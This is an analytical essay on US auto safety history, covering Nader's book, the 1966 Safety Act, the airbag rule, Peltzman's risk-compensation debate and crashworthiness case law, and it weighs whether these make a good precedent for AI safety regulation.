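# Unsafe at Any Speed and US auto safety regulation as a model for AI safety standards

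## The 1965 book and the 1966 Safety Act

The American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that the way manufacturers designed cars was killing and injuring people, while drivers took the blame. Less than a year later, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, giving the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. Some writers on artificial intelligence now treat this history as a precedent. They argue that technology companies, like the carmakers before them, both blame users for harm that a safer design would prevent and warn that regulation will kill innovation.

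Third Bit's May 2026 essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* addresses the warning about innovation. According to the essay, carmakers met every safety proposal with much the same arguments. They denied the harm, then claimed that nobody yet knew enough to regulate, then said that buyers would demand safety if they wanted it. Once a rule was in force, compliance cost less than the industry had predicted and safety became a selling point. On this view, technology companies that now predict ruin from privacy law or algorithmic transparency rules bear the burden of proof, because they are repeating a forecast that has already proved wrong. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) described a similar argument, which he first encountered in social media and now hears about generative AI: the systems are too complex and too important for outsiders to regulate, and only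 the companies that build them understand them.

O'Shea (2020), in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore—And It is a Good Thing*, wrote that the technology industry had until recently held users responsible for giving away their privacy or indulging in political extremism. She called these problems of design, a term she took from Nader's case against Detroit.

Whether the precedent supports either argument depends on what happened in the 1960s, and short accounts omit much of it. Third Bit, for instance, repeats the charge that the Chevrolet Corvair's suspension made it prone to roll over, although government tests later found no abnormal rollover risk.

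### The nut behind the wheel

Within 25 years of the first known fatal crash, cars had become the leading cause of accidental death in the United States, yet hardly anyone blamed the cars. According to 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel*, a radio documentary on the history of car safety, the standard explanation was reckless or incompetent drivers. Safety policy therefore relied on the "three Es" of engineering, enforcement and education. Enforcement and education dealt with drivers, and engineering meant road design.

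The industry openly defended this division of labor. In 1961 John F. Gordon, the president of General Motors (GM), told the National Safety Congress that giving up on teaching drivers and concentrating on making collisions harmless was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking." O'Shea noted that the audience applauded warmly.

Under the older approach, deaths per mile driven fell by 80 percent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, according to *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’*, a Quillette article by the historian Kenneth Whyte, a critic of Nader. But Americans were driving so much more that crashes still killed 34,000 to 39,000 people a year in the 1950s. And a driver's mistake can explain why a car left the road, but not why one occupant died and another walked away.

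### DeHaven, Haddon and the second collision

Hugh DeHaven came to that question through his own injuries. He was training with the Royal Flying Corps during the First World War when a plane crash ruptured his liver, pancreas and gallbladder but left his head unhurt. He concluded that a sharp knob on his safety belt had probably done the damage, and began to wonder whether people could be packaged better. He dropped eggs onto padding from increasing heights and found that an egg could survive a fall of 100 feet onto three inches of rubber. He then traced people who had lived through falls from tall buildings. Like the eggs, they had survived because something spread the impact over time and space.

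A body that stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 meters per second, a chest that stops over 5 centimeters undergoes an average deceleration of about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. At the same speed, stopping over 30 centimeters reduces that to about 30 times. The stopping distance depends on what the chest hits.

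In 1953 DeHaven began a year-long study with the Indiana State Police, using photographs of wrecks and reports from doctors and coroners to work out which part of the car had caused which injury. Steel knobs and hard dashboards did a lot of harm, but the steering column did the most. It was a rigid shaft that a frontal crash could drive back into the driver's chest. Physicians took up the same idea in the mid-1950s, distinguishing the first collision, between the car and whatever it hit, from the second collision, in which the occupant strikes the inside of the car an instant later. They asked manufacturers for padded dashboards, stronger door latches and collapsible steering columns. How well a car protects people in a crash, as distinct from how well it avoids one, came to be called crashworthiness.

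William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal vehicle safety program, generalized the idea. He divided a crash into three phases, before, during and after impact, and asked what the person, the vehicle and the surroundings contributed to each.

Suppose a driver takes a wet bend too fast, slides off the road and hits a tree at 30 miles per hour in a car with a rigid steering column. Before the crash, a soberer driver, better tires or a banked curve might have kept the car on the road. The crash lasts around a tenth of a second. The front of the car crumples and pushes the column backward while the driver, still moving at 30 miles per hour, is thrown onto it. A column that shortens under load would let his chest slow down over a longer distance, and a seat belt might keep him from hitting the wheel at all. Afterward, his survival depends on whether the doors open, whether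 the fuel catches fire and how soon a surgeon can stop the bleeding.

Haddon's scheme has nine compartments, three phases by three sources of trouble. Blaming the "nut behind the wheel" addresses only one of them, the person before the crash. The scheme also separates the cause of the crash from the cause of the injury. In the example, the driver was at fault for leaving the road, but the steering column killed him.

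### What Nader's book argued

Nader did not discover any of this, and his book draws heavily on the work of the injury researchers. He added the accusation that the manufacturers knew. According to 99% Invisible, they had even patented collapsible steering columns but were not fitting them.

Only the first of the book's eight chapters is about the Corvair. Elsewhere Nader criticized chrome and glossy dashboards that reflected sunlight into drivers' eyes, and automatic gear selectors that put reverse right beside low, so that a driver who missed by one notch went in the wrong direction. One chapter is about smog, and another is about the styling departments' power over engineers. In the chapter on the three Es, he wrote that the industry had created the slogan in the 1920s to draw attention away from the vehicle.

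Nader's spending figures became the best-known part of his argument. By his count, the industry spent about 23 cents per car on safety, while annual model changes, which were mostly styling, cost about $700 per car. O'Shea also cites his comparison with aviation, in which research spending was $166 per road death, only a quarter of it from industry, while spending on aviation safety was $53,000 per death.

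Nader's comparison of 23 cents with $700 is better evidence of priorities than of amounts spent, because the two figures measure different things and safety spending is hard to define. The $700 is what restyling added to the price a buyer paid, while the 23 cents is company spending. GM executives told a Senate panel in 1965 that the company had spent $1.25 million on outside safety research the previous year. GM later counted research, testing, engineering and driver training together and put the total at $193 million a year.

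The Corvair chapter has aged worst. The car was an unusual compact with its engine in the back. On the 1960–63 models, each rear wheel was fixed at a right angle to its own half of the axle, which swung up and down from a pivot near the middle of the car. In a hard turn, the body could rise and the outer rear wheel could tilt inward beneath it. The tire then rolled toward its edge and lost grip, and the heavy engine behind the axle could make the tail swing out. Chevrolet left off a front anti-roll bar that would have helped. It relied instead on soft front tires, at 15 pounds per square inch against 26 at the rear, which made the front slide before the back. Owners who inflated all four tires equally, as people did with other cars, unknowingly removed this safeguard.

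Chevrolet made the bar standard for 1964 and replaced the whole rear suspension for 1965. GM had therefore dropped the design Nader attacked by the time his book appeared, though it had sold more than 800,000 of the earlier cars.

In 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, had an early Corvair tested in Texas and hired three independent engineers to check the work. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair*, the comparison cars were a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen Beetle, a Renault and a later Corvair. The early Corvair behaved like a conventional car up to about 0.4 g of sideways acceleration, which is hard cornering, and its handling began to change only above that. The agency concluded in 1972 that the car had no abnormal tendency to lose control or roll over and handled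 at least as well as some of its contemporaries.

That finding compares the Corvair with other cars, two of which, the Beetle and the Renault, also had rear engines and swinging half-axles. Nader objected to the report, and Lamm wrote in *The Flaws that Undid the Corvair* that many experts still thought the car too prone to spin. Still, Nader had presented the Corvair as an exceptional act of irresponsibility, and the best tests of the car do not support that claim. The tests did not address the rest of his case, which concerned ordinary cars.

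### General Motors and the Senate

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened Senate hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, before the book came out, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. Almost nobody came until July, when GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, and its new president, James Roche, testified to a full room. Senator Robert Kennedy got them to acknowledge that GM had spent $1.25 million on outside safety research, against a profit of $1.7 billion.

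Donner had a serious argument, which the exchange overshadowed. He said GM worked within "a climate of public acceptance" in which buyers would pay for only so much safety, so new features began as options and became standard once people saw their use, as turn signals had. Third Bit answers that markets work for qualities people can judge, and nobody can judge a suspension or a steering column in a showroom. Later experience suggests that both had a point. 99% Invisible followed BMW engineers to a crash test at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes ratings. BMW had redesigned a model after a poor result because ratings, which buyers in 1965 did not have, now affect sales.

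By the end of 1965 GM was planning to investigate Nader. Its investigators told his acquaintances that they were checking him for a prospective employer, and asked about his politics and his sex life. They followed him, and women approached him in public in what he believed were attempts to entrap him. Nader told the press. On March 22, 1966, Roche apologized to him before Ribicoff's subcommittee. Nader sued, and used the settlement to start organizations that monitored government agencies.

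Dan Cordtz, who covered the story for *Fortune*, reported that many of the bill's supporters thought GM's conduct was the single most important factor in creating a climate for a tough law. Whyte concludes from this that Congress voted to punish a company and took little interest in safety. But news that the White House was preparing legislation had leaked by February, before anyone had exposed the detectives. This timing suggests that the scandal explains how strict the law was and how fast it passed better than it explains why there was a law at all. The vote was nearly unanimous, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the Act on September 9, 1966.

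### How the Act works

The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-563* (1966) is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause. It does this mainly through federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are binding rules on how a vehicle or part must perform in a stated test. The standards must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The government sets the required result and leaves the means to the manufacturer. For example, under an early standard, the steering column may not move back toward the driver by more than five inches in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier. Engineers can choose to make the column telescope, fold or break away. Before the government can write a rule like this, someone has to identify the injury and devise a test that reproduces its cause. DeHaven and others had spent more than a decade doing so for the steering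 column.

Manufacturers self-certify their cars by fixing a label to each one declaring that it meets the standards in force. No official examines the design before the car is sold. The government can buy cars and test them afterward, and it can act against a company whose label turns out to be false.

The Act required a manufacturer that discovered a safety defect to notify owners and the government, even if no standard covered the danger. Congress did not require manufacturers to repair defects until 1974.

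Medicines in the United States, by contrast, need government approval before they can be sold. Third Bit describes how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, received an application in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries. She kept asking for more data and did not approve it. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. The essay presents both drugs and cars as cases where industry resisted and regulation succeeded, but only drug companies have to wait, at their own expense, until an official is satisfied. A carmaker can sell at once, and if its certificate is wrong or its design has a fault nobody has written a test for, the first evidence may be injured customers. The 1966 Act is therefore not a precedent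 for licensing AI models before release.

Congress established NHTSA through the Highway Safety Act of 1970, though accounts often credit the 1966 Safety Act; Lemann (2021), in *The Last Battle Over Big Business*, dates the agency to 1966. The 1966 Safety Act provided for a National Traffic Safety Agency, and a companion law signed the same day set up a second agency for state highway safety programs. In October 1966 Congress created the Department of Transportation, which took over the work of both agencies and soon combined it in a National Highway Safety Bureau. NHTSA succeeded the bureau in 1970.

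### Whyte's case against the campaign

Whyte's book *The Sack of Detroit* (2021) is the fullest attack on the story told by Nader's admirers. Whyte argues that Nader was not a lone crusader. By his account, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then a Labor Department official, employed Nader at $15,000 a year, more than twice the typical household income. Nader kept drawing that salary while he advised Ribicoff, and he testified before Ribicoff's panel as an independent witness. His central idea came from doctors and from Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer who had written about suing carmakers over unsafe design. The record supports Whyte on most of this. Lemann, who reviewed the book with little sympathy, also traces the theory to Katz and DeHaven, and Nader's own *Auto Safety* praised the Alabama congressman Kenneth Roberts as a pioneer who had taken up the subject in 1956.

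Roberts also matters to Whyte because he was behind a measure that let the General Services Administration require padded dashboards, stronger windshields and other equipment in the cars it bought for the federal government. Carmakers complained but adopted nearly all of it across their ranges before the 1966 Act. Whyte takes this as proof that light government intervention was working. It is a good argument against the idea that nothing happened until Nader came along, but a poor one against government standards, since the equipment requirements were themselves government standards, applied through purchasing. Whyte conceded this in a reply to critics beneath Indie Auto's *Whyte’s The Sack of Detroit gives auto history a hard-core libertarian spin* (2021), writing that some regulation of car interiors was "absolutely necessary" and would not have come about without government.

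Whyte's claim of lasting economic harm is much weaker. He shows that Corvair sales fell by two-thirds, that GM's total sales dropped in February 1966, and that its shares went from $105 to $66 over the year. The timing suggests that the campaign did harm, at least for a while. But the whole stock market fell in 1966, with the Dow Jones average down about 19 percent. The Corvair's prospects were also poor anyway. Indie Auto quotes *Consumer Guide*, which cites Chevrolet documents showing that work on a conventional replacement began in 1964. Whyte reasonably replies that this cannot explain a collapse within weeks at the start of 1966. But he is wrong that the car was out of production within two years; GM built it until May 1969.

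He then blames the campaign for GM's long decline and for the end of American enterprise as it had been, and warns that technology companies may decline too. Lemann objected that Toyota and Honda had to meet the same standards to sell cars in America, yet prospered. The more common explanations for GM's decline are better and cheaper imports and the company's heavy commitments on wages, pensions and health care. These fit the following decades better than a bad year in 1966 does.

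Finally, Whyte argues that the campaign led to avoidable deaths. By focusing on the car, he says, Nader and Congress excused drivers and delayed laws on seat-belt use and drunk driving that would have done more good. Nader did oppose compulsory belt use, and told a government hearing in 1983 that such laws do not work. The harm from any delay depends on how much the vehicle standards achieved by themselves, and researchers disagree about that.

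## The airbag rule and the dispute over what made cars safer

From January 1968, federal Standard 208 required seat belts in every new car, but most people did not wear them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation therefore proposed requiring passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Airbags did not reach every new car until the late 1990s, and in the meantime economists and engineers argued over whether the federal standards had saved any lives.

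Two devices could meet the proposal. An automatic belt stays attached to the door and wraps around the occupant as the door closes. An airbag is a folded nylon bag in the steering wheel or dashboard. When a car hits a barrier at 30 miles per hour, the occupants stay in their seats for about 50 milliseconds while the front end crumples. In that time, sensors detect the deceleration and gas fills the bag, so the driver hits the bag instead of the steering wheel. Early bags often burst out at 200 miles per hour or more, according to Charles Kahane's 2015 report for NHTSA, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

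### The interlock and the years of delay

By Justice Byron White's count in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the rule went through about 60 official notices in its first dozen years. The agency postponed the first deadline from January 1972 to August 1975 while it revised its tests. Chrysler challenged the rule in court, and in 1972 a federal appeals court accepted the case for passive restraints but threw out the test procedure because it lacked the objectivity that the 1966 Act required. The requirement had no legal force until the agency wrote a better test.

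In the interim, cars built from August 1973 needed either passive restraints or an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Most manufacturers chose the interlock, and the public hated it. In October 1974 Congress banned it, along with continuous warning buzzers, and gave itself the power to veto a future passive restraint rule.

Earlier that year, at a manufacturer's suggestion, NHTSA had agreed to accept automatic belts that people could unbuckle, provided that an interlock and a buzzer encouraged them to buckle up again. After Congress banned both, the agency dropped the condition but kept accepting the belts, which later proved important.

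In December 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, found passive restraints feasible and affordable. But he suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 issued a new rule that would start with large cars in the 1982 model year and cover all cars by 1984. By then GM had stopped offering optional airbags, after selling about 10,000 cars with them in the 1974 and 1975 model years. No manufacturer offered airbags on a new American car again until the mid-1980s.

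### The 1981 rescission and the State Farm decision

In February 1981, weeks after President Reagan took office, Transportation Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rule, citing the industry's financial difficulties. NHTSA rescinded it that October. In 1977 the agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and nearly all of those belts would be detachable. NHTSA reasoned that many people would detach them permanently. It could not confidently predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, so it would not make the industry spend about $1 billion to comply.

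State Farm and other insurers sued. A US court can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court, held that withdrawing a safety standard must pass the same test as issuing one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed it on airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, but it had not written one sentence about that option.

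The justices split five to four on the detachable belts. In Volkswagen Rabbits, 34 percent of people with manual belts wore them, compared with 84 percent of those with automatic belts. NHTSA had discounted those figures because the Rabbit's automatic belts came with an interlock and their buyers were not typical. The objection was fair, but GM had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and use there was still 70 percent with automatic belts and 31 percent with manual ones. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the agency's doubts reasonable and added that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the last.

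The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install airbags. In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a compromise. Carmakers would phase in passive restraints between September 1986 and September 1989, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws that met federal conditions. Carmakers campaigned for such laws and many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the conditions to cancel the rule. *Life and Death Every Quarter Hour* (Brubaker, 2017) reports that belt use stayed below 20 percent until the mid-1980s. It then began to rise and kept rising for years.

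At first manufacturers mostly met the rule with automatic belts, but buyers preferred airbags. In 1988 Chrysler committed to switching, and by 1991 every domestic manufacturer had made a driver's airbag standard on some popular models. In the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, Congress required airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. Carmakers met the deadline for cars a year early.

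### The people airbags killed

NHTSA's crash test helped make the early airbags dangerous. The test simulated a 30-mile-per-hour crash with an adult dummy, which was unbelted because fewer than one person in five wore a seat belt in the early 1980s. An airbag needs a lot of gas to stop a large unbelted man, and it pushes hardest as it leaves its housing. A baby in a rear-facing seat is always close enough to be hit at that moment. An unbelted child can slide that close when the driver brakes, and a short driver may always sit that close.

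By late 1995, NHTSA had identified 30 people killed by airbags in otherwise survivable crashes. By January 2009, it had confirmed that airbags had killed 191 children, including 29 infants in rear-facing seats, and 92 adult drivers. Those figures do not count children whom airbags may have saved in worse crashes, so Kahane also compared death rates. Front-seat passengers aged 12 and under were 22 percent more likely to die with an early airbag than with none. He estimated that airbags killed 188 more children than they saved from 1993 to 2012.

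The agency had known of the danger. Kahane lists the risk to children and to people sitting too close to the airbag among the reasons for the rule's postponements before 1984.

From 1995, NHTSA allowed pickup trucks and other vehicles without a usable back seat to have a switch that turned off the passenger airbag. Like seat belts, the switch depended on people using it correctly. A survey in 2000 found the airbag on for 26 percent of front-seat passengers aged one to six, and off for 15 percent of adults aged 20 to 59.

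In March 1997 the agency began allowing a gentler test on a sled. Within two model years nearly all manufacturers had adopted less forceful airbags, most by removing some propellant. The rate at which airbags killed children fell by 83 percent, while adults lost no measurable protection. Between 2003 and 2006 manufacturers phased in airbags that inflate gently or not at all when a sensor detects a light passenger. As of January 2009, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from these airbags.

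Airbags also saved fewer people than NHTSA had promised. Its researchers compared drivers with the passengers beside them. In fatal crashes of cars without airbags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.932. In cars with an airbag only for the driver, the numbers were 3,654 and 4,420, a ratio of 0.827. Comparing two people in the same crash largely cancels out the effect of its severity. The airbag therefore cut the driver's risk of death by 1 − 0.827/0.932, or about 11 percent. A second method gave 13 percent, and NHTSA settled on 12.

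In 1977 NHTSA predicted that airbags would reduce deaths among people not wearing belts by 40 percent, but the measured reduction is 14 percent. Airbags had protected dummies in 35-mile-per-hour barrier tests, so analysts assumed they would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes up to that speed. In 1984 two NHTSA analysts reviewed about 800 actual deaths and concluded that an airbag would probably have made no difference in 72 to 77 percent of them, often because the victim had hit the side of the car or been thrown from it.

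A 12 percent reduction would have prevented at most about 4,000 of the 33,000 deaths of car and light-truck occupants in 1987. The delay therefore led to many deaths, but well under half of the 9,000 a year implied by NHTSA's 1977 forecast.

### Peltzman's challenge

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, which concluded that the first federal standards had saved no lives on balance. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the equipment he had in mind: seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment.

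Peltzman fitted an equation to annual US figures from 1947 to 1965, relating the death rate to the cost of an accident, income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of young drivers and a time trend. He then used it to predict what the death rate would have been after 1965 without regulation, and compared the predictions with the actual rate. If the standards had worked as the engineers thought, the actual rate would have been well below the predicted one, but it wasn't. Peltzman wrote that he was most confident in the result that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

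His explanation was risk compensation, the idea that people who are better protected take more risks. Suppose a device cuts drivers' risk of death per crash by 20 percent. If drivers then have 25 percent more crashes, as many of them die as before, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians would be worse off, because a padded dashboard doesn't protect them from the extra crashes. Peltzman reported that pattern in his national figures, with fewer deaths than predicted inside cars and more outside them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also published in 1975, he put the behavioral claim more cautiously, finding evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking."

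Critics first challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found that they were too unstable for prediction, used some arbitrarily chosen variables, and omitted important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on national trends, while other researchers had found that seat belts and designs that met the standards greatly reduced occupant deaths.

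Robertson's later paper, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), addressed the pedestrian question more directly. It compared cars built under the standards with older ones, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and adjusting for vehicle age. Occupants of the regulated cars died less often per mile, and those cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If better protection had made drivers much more reckless, the regulated cars should have killed more of these people. The comparison is imperfect because people who drive newer cars may drive differently.

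Risk compensation can also be partial. On his site Science Serving Society, traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans writes the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the engineering estimate, where *f* represents drivers' responses. If drivers do not respond, *f* is 0. Peltzman's claim amounts to *f* = −1, and a value of −0.3 would mean that drivers' responses cancel 30 percent of the expected benefit.

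Later research on seat belts suggests a value closer to 0 than to −1. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used state data on belt use and found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths. They found no significant support for the idea that belts encourage careless driving, although they also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. Angry Bear's *Peltzman Effect* cites their study against Peltzman's theory. Peltzman stood by his account of an offsetting response in a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

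### Kahane's estimate and the death rate

Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. To illustrate his method, suppose 1,000 drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have cut the remainder by 42 percent, to 510, and airbags would have cut that by 25.3 percent, to 381. Kahane worked backward from actual deaths, so for every 381 belted drivers who die in such crashes in modern cars, he counted another 619 as saved.

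The total is an estimate of the lives saved by the equipment, and regulation deserves only part of the credit. It includes features that manufacturers installed before any standard required them, and some that no standard ever required. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes more than half of the total to seat belts. Kahane's annual figure more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, mainly because state laws, which Nader had opposed, made people buckle belts that their cars already had.

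Kahane's method also takes each crash as given. If safer cars had caused extra crashes, he would not have subtracted the extra deaths, so his total alone cannot refute Peltzman.

Kahane's yearly figures suggest another reason why Peltzman found no effect. Kahane estimates that in 1972, deaths of car and light-truck occupants would have been about 5 percent higher without the safety equipment. Many older cars were still on the road, and few people wore belts. Most of the 20 percent effect that Peltzman was looking for may therefore not have existed, however drivers behaved, and a 5 percent effect would be hard to detect with unstable equations based on national data.

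The long-run fall in the US traffic death rate looks like a clear success. Nader's *U.S. Auto Safety Has Progressed Considerably in 20 Years* (1985) gives 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1965 (mistakenly printed as 1945) and 2.6 in 1984. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though first-quarter rates tend to be lower than full-year rates.

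But deaths per mile had already fallen steeply for decades before 1966, and much else changed afterward. For occupants of cars and light trucks, Kahane separated the risk attributable to the vehicle from the risk attributable to everything else, including roads, medicine and the age of drivers. With both set at 100 in 1960, the vehicle risk had fallen to 44 by 2012 and the other risk to 43. Multiplying the two gives the actual decline in deaths per mile, from 100 to 19.

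The timing also differs, since the vehicle index was still above 90 in 1975. Most of the improvement in the 1966 Act's first decade came from other changes: the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years, the interstate highways opened, and the energy crisis led to a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

After 1983 the vehicle index fell from 87 to 44. If drivers had canceled that gain by taking more risks, the index for everything else would have risen from 51 to about 101, but it fell to 43. Better roads and less drunk driving could have hidden some risk compensation, but they would have had to halve the death rate by themselves to hide a complete offset, which makes Peltzman's strong claim implausible for this period.

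### Crawford's solutionism and the airbag

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, uses this kind of history in his arguments about AI. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, he urges people who favor technology to acknowledge its risks and work on solving them. He calls this attitude solutionism, and rejects both complacent optimism and defeatist pessimism about AI. He sees safety as part of progress. For a long time people made technology safer by learning from disasters, which worked but meant that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place." He wants more of the safety work on AI to be done before disasters happen. He often uses cars as an example, usually for a few sentences at a time.

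He develops the history in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He writes that roads became safer through inventions such as seat belts and airbags, but also through traffic lights, divided highways, driver's education, licensing and campaigns against drunk driving. Kahane's two indexes support this account.

Crawford objects to the story that technologists create problems and activists and lawmakers solve them. He calls it misleading because it leaves out the technical work and sets up a needless rivalry between the two groups. For instance, a 1938 law required companies to test drugs for safety, but scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then spent two decades working out how to test them. DeHaven's work on the steering column also fits Crawford's account.

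The airbag fits less well. GM was selling cars with airbags in 1974, but most buyers could not get one until around 1990. Engineers still had work to do, especially on the passenger side, but the main obstacles were public resistance, industry opposition and changes of administration. It took a lawsuit, a federal rule and finally a statute to overcome them. One of Crawford's own cases, the catalytic converter, is similar. The engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust in 1954, and carmakers made converters standard in 1975, after clean air laws had forced them to cut emissions.

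Neither account covers the part insurers played. Insurers sponsored Underwriters Laboratories, whose testing of electrical products is Crawford's leading example of technical safety work, and they brought the State Farm case. In both cases, they were paying for the damage. Crawford compares the outside organizations that test AI models to Underwriters Laboratories, but he does not say who would take the insurers' role.

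He fears an agency that would review every AI system and demand proof of safety before approving it. He thinks that could end as nuclear power did, "where nothing gets approved and progress stalls for decades." He prefers the Department of Transportation's approach to self-driving cars, under which companies have kept developing the technology and deployed it step by step. He draws this contrast briefly and doesn't examine either system in detail. The approach he favors resembles self-certification under the 1966 Act.

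Correcting mistakes after a product is on sale works when the early mistakes are small. Each airbag death was a separate event that investigators could study, and manufacturers could change the next model. Even so, the last redesigned airbags arrived in 2006, more than ten years after NHTSA recognized the pattern of deaths. Crawford imagines AI controlling power plants and financial markets, where one failure could harm many people before anyone had learned from it.

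He concedes part of this, writing that rogue AI or engineered pathogens may be far more dangerous than earlier technologies and that nobody can foresee every hazard from theory. He proposes testing early and relying on the researchers closest to the technology. The airbag shows that this approach can fall far short. NHTSA knew about the risk to children and still wrote a test that encouraged overpowered bags. Its forecast of the benefit was nearly three times too high, even though about 12,000 airbag-equipped cars had already been built.

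## Crashworthiness in court and claims against AI developers

The federal standards governed new cars and did not compensate people already hurt by older designs, who had to sue. Until 1916, most drivers could not sue the manufacturer, because under a 19th-century rule a maker owed a duty of care only to its direct buyers, and most drivers bought from dealers.

Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car threw him out. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that if carelessness in making a product would endanger life, the maker owes a duty of care to anyone it can expect to use the product. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier but could have found the flaw by inspecting the wheel.

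MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. The California Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a power tool that William Greenman's wife had given him and hit him in the forehead. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a maker is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product, because the maker can bear the cost better than the victim. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize US law and strongly influence judges, put a similar rule into section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts. Under that section, a seller must pay for the harm done by a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if the seller took all possible care.

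A crumbling wheel is plainly defective, but a rigid steering column is harder to classify because every car of that model has one and it works as intended until the car crashes.

### Evans, Larsen and the extra injury

*Evans v. General Motors* (1966) concerned a death in a car whose X-shaped frame had no side rails. A divided federal appeals court held that GM had no duty to design cars for crashes. The majority wrote that GM could foresee crashes, but that "the intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions." It added that legislatures could require cars that were safe to crash if the public wanted them.

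Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took the opposite view. Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed 1963 Corvair when a head-on crash pushed the steering mechanism into his head. His claim concerned the steering shaft, not the rear suspension that Nader attacked. The shaft was a single solid piece that began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires and ended in front of the driver. Larsen alleged that a crash at the left front corner would drive it back into the driver.

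GM again argued that cars were not made for colliding. The judges called this "much too narrow and unrealistic." They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in a crash that injures or kills someone, and concluded that a maker cannot treat crashes as outside a car's normal use. They held that GM had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, though it had no duty to build an accident-proof car. When GM objected that the law should not single out carmakers, the judges agreed and said the same duty applied to all manufacturers.

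The trial judge had thrown out Larsen's case before trial, so the appeals court assumed his allegations were true and sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair's steering was defective. Other courts adopted its reasoning, and the court that had decided Evans overruled it in 1977.

Under Larsen, the maker pays only for the injury that its design added. If a crash causes $400,000 of injury but would have caused $100,000 in a reasonably designed car, the maker owes $300,000. Whoever caused the crash, who may be the injured driver, is responsible for the other $100,000. GM objected that nobody could separate the two amounts, and courts still disagree about what to do when the evidence is too weak to separate them. Some make the injured person prove the added amount, so a driver who cannot may get nothing. Under the Institute's third Restatement, published in 1998, a driver who proves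 that the defect made the injuries worse can recover the full $400,000 if nobody can separate the amounts.

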